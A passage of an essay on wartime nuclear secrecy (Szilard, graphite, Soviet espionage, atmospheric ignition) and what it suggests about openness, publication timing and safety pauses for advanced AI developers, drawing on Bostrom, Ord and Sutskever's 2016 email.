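Szilard tried again in 1940. In February he sent *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked the editor not to print it yet. He also used the paper to pressure the government, by having Albert Einstein warn that it would be published unless someone stopped it. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would make a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb.

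The government left censorship to the physicists. On 15 June, *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley researchers, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, on the first step towards making plutonium. They hadn't seen its connection with bombs, but others did and protested, some from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee passed harmless papers and showed sensitive ones to only a few people. It promised authors to publish their work eventually, with its original date. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, more than a year before the country entered the war.

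The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace that censorship by physicists later turned into government secrecy under civilians, and by 1943 into military secrecy (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014). He said that even the military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war, but it became permanent.

### The graphite measurement

The best-known argument that this secrecy worked concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In spring 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper over Szilard's wish to keep the figure secret, but George Pegram, the head of their department, persuaded Fermi not to publish.

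In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured neutron absorption in German graphite and got a much higher figure than the Americans had. Germany gave up on graphite, relied on heavy water, and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Weart wrote that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the measurements and doubt this account. Physicists on both sides had relied on an inaccurate 1935 figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made their estimates of absorption about a fifth too high. The corrected results, in millibarns (a unit for how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons), still show a large difference between the materials:

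| Graphite | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, the best available in quantity in Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Graphite made for Fermi's reactor in 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

The figure for pure carbon would be 3.2, so Bothe's graphite really was worse, mainly because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Fermi's 1940 figure for carbon was 3.0, but Park and colleagues think he got so close only because his experiment had errors of its own. The Americans got 4.9 when they repeated the experiment in 1942.

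German physicists also found the explanation without American help. Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. In its review of February 1942, the German army mentioned the impurity but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. American physicists had meanwhile found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and the government gave their orders priority over the rest of the graphite industry. Germany had nothing comparable and was short of coke even for making steel.

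Fermi's figure might still have helped German physicists. It matched a prediction by Werner Heisenberg, so they might have looked for impurities sooner and tried harder to remove them. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the countries that needed it seem not to have noticed.

Withholding Turner's paper on plutonium may have delayed the Soviet Union, but it did little to keep the idea from Germany, the country Szilard was worried about. Ord reports that German physicists worked out the idea for themselves within about two months of Turner, while the Soviet Union learned of it through spies in 1943.

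MIRI's summary concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Germany's own secrecy probably also slowed the project. The army passed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's result. Supporters of publication worry about mistakes going uncorrected in this way. The Americans had a similar problem in 1941, when the head of their uranium committee filed away a British report on how to build a bomb without showing it to his scientists.

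### What the silence gave away

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, saw that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Flerov had a personal reason to notice, because he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a Soviet physicist's recollection that the lack of any American response to this report helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

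The letter may have had little effect on what Stalin did. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway gives more weight to spies. A summary of the British bomb report reached Moscow in autumn 1941, but the Soviet Union was fighting for survival and its intelligence chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work.

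The Soviet bomb project was still small in May 1945, when its leaders asked for about 400 more people. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August, Stalin made the project the country's highest priority, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people. The project therefore accelerated most when the Soviet Union saw what the bomb could do. Ord explains that governments had been reluctant to commit huge sums because nobody knew whether a bomb was feasible. Hiroshima removed that doubt without revealing how to build one. OpenAI's release of o1 similarly showed that reasoning models were feasible without revealing how to build them.

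Six days after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the bomb project. The report described how to separate uranium and make plutonium but left out the hardest parts of the bomb's design. Officials cut one sentence, which mentioned a problem that can shut down a reactor, from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, found the missing sentence and realised it was important.

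### The fear of a German bomb

Szilard and many other refugees supported an American bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. But in February 1942 the German army decided that uranium research would not affect the war soon enough, and handed it to civilians. That September, the United States began the expansion known as the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Holloway reports an estimate of about 1,000 people for the whole German effort.

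*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on this case and the later missile race, argues that the Americans were racing because of a mistake, and that this made the world more dangerous. Ord finds it surprising that the Allies spied so little on the German project when they feared it so much. But fear of Germany wasn't the only reason the American project expanded. Wellerstein thinks the turning point came when British scientists convinced American officials that a bomb was feasible. With Germany winning much of the war, it would also have been reckless to assume that Heisenberg and his colleagues had given up.

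The better evidence about races comes from the period after the fear of a German bomb had gone. In November 1944, an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The Manhattan Project had already spent more than half its money by then, and it continued. The United States was still at war with Japan, and officials also had to justify the cost. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

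Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb effort. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project on moral grounds. Rotblat later wrote that when he talked to colleagues, the reason they gave most often for staying was scientific curiosity. Some thought the bomb would save American lives, and others feared for their careers. He had to agree not to tell them why he was leaving, so secrecy kept his example from influencing anyone else.

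The physicist Niels Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before the United States used it, hoping to prevent an arms race. A government committee eventually recommended telling Stalin that the bomb existed without explaining how to make it, which is close to the middle position in the AI debate. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman mentioned only a weapon of unusual destructive force. Holloway sympathized with Bohr when he began his research, but came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever he was told. He still thinks a franker statement might have reduced the bitterness that followed, though he admits that Stalin could have taken it as a threat.

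### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, at a secret meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion could get hot enough to set off a reaction in nitrogen in the air. A reaction that spread through the atmosphere would have killed everyone. Hans Bethe soon calculated that such a spread was practically impossible, because the hot gas would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it.

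Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They found that energy losses would always exceed gains, even on pessimistic assumptions. Losses were about 1.6 times gains at the worst point, which occurred at temperatures far above anything a fission bomb could produce. They nevertheless recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

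The Manhattan Project's calculations of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere show that people in a secret race will sometimes check for a catastrophe. The scientists had a strong reason to check, since the fire would have killed them too, and the work barely delayed the project because a few theorists could do it while everyone else carried on. The episode doesn't show that an AI developer would accept a six-month delay for safety work.

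Only people already inside the project could look for errors. They were right about the atmosphere, but in 1954 American bomb designers made a serious mistake about another nuclear reaction. They assumed one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, and the bomb was two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

### What carries over to AI

In 1939 Szilard needed very few people to cooperate in keeping fission results secret. Only the groups in Paris and New York were doing the crucial neutron experiment, and nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor. He still failed, because one team refused. A pact among AI researchers would be much harder to arrange, because there are many thousands of them and they can post their work online without asking an editor. But a leading AI company can protect its own discoveries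 without a pact by controlling only its own staff, although it can't stop others from finding the same thing.

In 1939, physicists who kept quiet risked losing credit and funding, which is why Breit promised to record the original dates of withheld papers and Szilard proposed extra pay for young researchers. Ord notes that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a selfish interest in publishing. A leading AI company, by contrast, usually has a commercial interest in secrecy, so its silence is much weaker evidence of concern about safety than Szilard's was.

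Physical resources limited nuclear programmes, as they limit AI developers now. Scientific work made up only 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, and most of the rest went on building and running huge plants. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough uranium. The United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, but the Soviets later found large deposits in eastern Germany. Better methods reduced the need for huge plants. After the war, small teams used existing engineering techniques to build working centrifuges, which separated uranium about 50 times as efficiently as the wartime methods. Algorithmic progress similarly reduces the physical resources that AI developers need.

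Supporters of secrecy exaggerate when they say that one unpublished number kept Hitler from getting the bomb, but their opponents can exaggerate too. After the war, former project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. They were right that other countries could work out the basic physics. But the details were worth hiding, because the first Soviet bomb followed a stolen American design, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

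Ord concludes from those thefts that an AI developer can't count on having time for safety work at the end and should do it alongside the rest of its research, because key ideas can leak within two months to two years even from a project as secure as Los Alamos.

The largest difference between fission and AI is the kind of harm people fear. The physicists mainly feared that Hitler would get a working atomic bomb, a weapon meant to destroy a city. People who worry about advanced AI are often more afraid of a system that does something its developer never intended, which could happen to a well-meaning company too. Keeping a weapon from an enemy can be worthwhile even if the side that is ahead does no safety work, but the case for AI secrecy depends on the leading developer using its extra time for caution. The Manhattan Project is poor evidence that it would. The United States was far ahead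 by 1945, and it used its lead to finish the bomb and drop two on Japan.

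## Whether early openness and late openness have different effects

Physicists published freely on fission in early 1939, but by the summer of 1940 they were keeping sensitive results out of American journals. AI developers could also change their policy as the technology becomes more dangerous. In 2017 Bostrom considered three periods separately: the short term, when people use existing techniques; the medium term, when openness affects how much new research companies do; and the long term, when developers build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

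### The short term

Publishing a technique lets more people use it at little extra cost. Bostrom expected the results to be mostly good. For example, better AI drivers could eventually prevent most road deaths, which then numbered about 1.2 million a year. He also listed dangers, such as autonomous weapons, surveillance and lost jobs, but thought economic growth would probably outweigh them. A developer can withhold work with an obviously harmful use, such as the code for a weapon, but it can't separate the harmful uses of most basic research from the good ones, because a better way to train models helps with almost everything.

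He thought the short-term effect would be small, since researchers had already published so much. That is less true in 2026, because the leading American companies withhold most of their methods. Publishing them would therefore help both other users and close rivals more than it would have in 2017.

### Rewarding inventors and spreading inventions

The medium term is harder to judge because a company that has to give away its inventions may invent less. Economists distinguish static efficiency, making the best use of existing inventions, from dynamic efficiency, producing new ones at a good rate. Secrecy and patents reduce static efficiency but can increase dynamic efficiency.

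Suppose that under secrecy the best training methods become twice as efficient every year, but most developers are a year behind. A new law then makes everyone publish. All developers get the best methods immediately, but companies do less research, so the methods improve only 1.8-fold a year. For about six and a half years, most developers have better methods than they would have had under secrecy, and after that they have worse ones. If the law slows improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the benefit lasts less than two and a half years. Bostrom similarly concludes that openness could be worth slightly slower progress, but that a large slowdown would probably outweigh the benefits.

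Nobody knows how large the loss would be for AI. Companies would still have some reasons to do research. They need skilled researchers to understand and use other people's ideas, and the first company to learn that something works can profit from knowing early. A company can also give away software and sell technical support for it. Researchers, especially talented young ones, like to publish because it builds their reputations, so openness helps a company recruit them.

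A single company's decision to publish is more likely to speed up progress than a law requiring publication, because the company's rivals can still profit from their own secrets. But Bostrom cites a 2003 model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free inventions can displace so much commercial research that growth slows. Bostrom thinks openness is more likely to speed up progress when the work is theoretical or improves a process than when it produces something that competes with existing products. Training methods mostly improve a process. Free model weights compete more directly with what other companies sell, so DeepSeek's weights might discourage rivals' research more than its technical reports do.

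Slower research would make most users worse off. But it could improve safety, because a law that slowed the whole field would leave more time to prepare for dangerous systems.

### Publishing first and stopping later

Bostrom's long-term concerns are the control problem, which is how to make AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people who control it use it for the common good. He expects slightly more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of progress, so he gives more weight to how openness affects competition and outside participation.

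Openness is most dangerous near the end of the race, when a leader may need to pause. If that stage is many years away, methods that developers publish today would probably have spread by then anyway. Bostrom therefore suggests that a project might start open and close later, which would keep the early benefits and avoid the danger near the end.

The developer would have to stop publishing before the decisive stage began. Suppose the stage begins in January 2030 and the developer can keep a method secret for 18 months. By then, rivals will know a method developed in 2027 even if the developer never publishes it. But a method developed in January 2029 would still be secret, so publishing it would shorten the developer's lead when it most needed one. The developer should therefore stop publishing in mid-2028, or earlier if better security lets it keep secrets longer.

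Estimates of how long secrets last vary widely. Aschenbrenner expected key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and Ord's nuclear cases suggest a range from two months to two years.

Early publication can still have lasting effects. It may bring the decisive stage forward, leaving less time for safety work. Bostrom noted in 2017 that AI safety was probably growing faster than AI research as a whole, so a delay could have let safety work catch up. Early publication can also create competitors who remain after it stops. Google's 2017 Transformer paper helped OpenAI overtake Google, which couldn't reverse that by publishing less afterwards.

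A developer that starts closed can open later, but it can't make a published method secret again. Bostrom mentions this in a note as a possible disadvantage of starting open.

### Sutskever's email

The clearest statement of this strategy inside a company is Sutskever's email to OpenAI's other founders on 2 January 2016. It was prompted by an email to Musk from a rival, Demis Hassabis, who argued that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and might increase the danger. Hassabis linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. His email is an exhibit from Musk's lawsuit, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026).

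Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied the same day. He acknowledged the danger Alexander had described, but proposed that OpenAI share everything in the short term, and possibly the medium term, and then become less open as it got closer to building AI.

Bostrom's reasons for early openness mainly concerned public benefits, but Sutskever's only stated reason was recruitment. A company that publishes to attract researchers has less reason to continue once it can attract them with money or powerful computers. OpenAI published Sutskever's email in 2024 and cited it as evidence that its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI.

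Sutskever didn't say how the founders would know that they were close enough to stop.

### A promise that a developer can withdraw

Bostrom pointed out that a developer that keeps the option to stop being open can't use its openness as a promise to share the benefits of AI. If it would be very hard to stop, the promise is more believable, but the developer may have to share its methods when doing so is most dangerous.

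OpenAI was able to stop being open. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Musk accused it in a lawsuit of breaking a commitment to open-source its language models, and the company said there had never been a formal founding agreement. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland rejected Musk's claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure. The verdict therefore gives rivals little guidance on whether they could hold a developer to a public statement about openness.

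OpenAI's public statement in December 2015 encouraged its researchers to publish, but the email shows that within a month its research director was privately planning for the company to become less open. A developer could avoid misleading anyone by announcing from the start that it would eventually become less open, and by making a separate, binding promise to share the profits.

### Whether the decisive stage has begun

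Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives one way to define the decisive stage. He divides the future into the time before a company could launch full AGI and the time after, when it could launch but might choose to wait. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the second period, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a system has a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe when it is ready. Safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is about 1.3 years, which reduces the risk to about 10 per cent. The first 3.6 months alone reduce it to 14 per cent, so even a short lead would be very useful when the system is ready. He thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead.

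His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before fully deploying it. The paper is about timing, not openness, but this advice fits well with publishing early and stopping later. Early openness would probably speed up progress towards AGI, and later secrecy would protect the lead that a developer needs for a pause.

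Bostrom said that nobody could yet launch full AGI, so by his definition the decisive stage had not begun when he wrote the paper. The paper was out by February 2026, when Clark (2026) discussed it in *Import AI 445*, so it came before most of that year's evidence about AI speeding up its own development.

That evidence, especially METR's findings about Anthropic, is the best reason to think the stage has begun. If AI is already helping to build its successors, a leading developer may not have a clear moment later when it can stop and finish the safety work. A method that speeds up research could also be more valuable to a rival now than a few years ago.

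There are good reasons to doubt this. Tadepalli and nostalgebraist question how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI and whether it will continue, and METR itself agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. AI can do much of a company's research without being able to do all of it, or being powerful enough to let its first owner dominate everyone else.

For a developer deciding whether to publish, the disagreement may matter less than it seems. If secrets last 18 months and the decisive stage will probably begin within that time, the developer should already have stopped publishing its newest methods. Someone who thinks the stage is ten years away can reasonably think it's too early to stop. Even a cautious leader could publish methods several years old, since its rivals probably know most of them.

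Companies may also stop publishing their methods too early, because they profit from secrecy. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's methods in March 2023. If secrets last 18 months, withholding them then would have been necessary only if the decisive stage had begun by September 2024, and that date now looks too early. OpenAI couldn't have known that, but it also had a commercial reason not to keep publishing until later.

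### People alive now and future generations

People who agree about all these effects can still disagree about whether faster AI is good. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting view, which considers only people who already exist, from an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. On the person-affecting view, delay does harm because people die while waiting for treatments that advanced AI might provide. On the impersonal view, even a delay of several decades can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely, because extinction would rule out all later generations.

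His 2026 paper takes the first view. In its simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If superintelligence works safely, they have 1,400 years left, because it keeps their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

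Waiting can still be better than launching immediately. If the risk starts at *p* and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *r*, the best delay in years is

ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]/*r*,

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. The risk at launch is then still about 19 per cent.

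The same formula gives a very different answer on the impersonal view. Suppose the only downside of waiting is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that something else wipes out humanity, and that a successful launch removes this risk. The best delay is then 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is below 1 per cent. If the yearly risk from other causes is 1 per cent, the best delay is eight years. Bostrom pointed out in 2017 that faster AI might prevent other disasters, such as engineered pandemics, so even someone who cares about all future generations wouldn't always want to wait.

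This also affects how much risk openness is worth. For people alive now, getting superintelligence a year sooner is worth at most 1.9 percentage points of extra risk in the 2026 model, if the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. That limit is too high for short delays, because the model assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. Bostrom's 2017 paper put the real figure at almost 1 per cent, which would lower the limit to about 0.7 points. If publishing methods late in a race added much more risk than that, the time saved wouldn't justify it on either view.

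People alive now might have another reason to favour openness. Bostrom noted in 2017 that a closer race makes it more likely that many people will share the benefits of AI. For one person, going from nothing to a small share of an enormously rich future may matter far more than going from a small share to a large one. Someone who cares only about existing people might therefore accept some extra danger to avoid being left out.

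Existing people would also disagree with one another, because those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. An introductory note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says Bostrom had planned to cover the impersonal view too, but left it for later work that might never appear.

The mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper's support for faster AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race could kill him before he reaches 65, so his objection concerns people alive now as well as future generations. In Bostrom's own model, a long delay can be best if the risk is high enough. If the initial risk were 80 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, waiting nearly 14 years would be best for people alive now.
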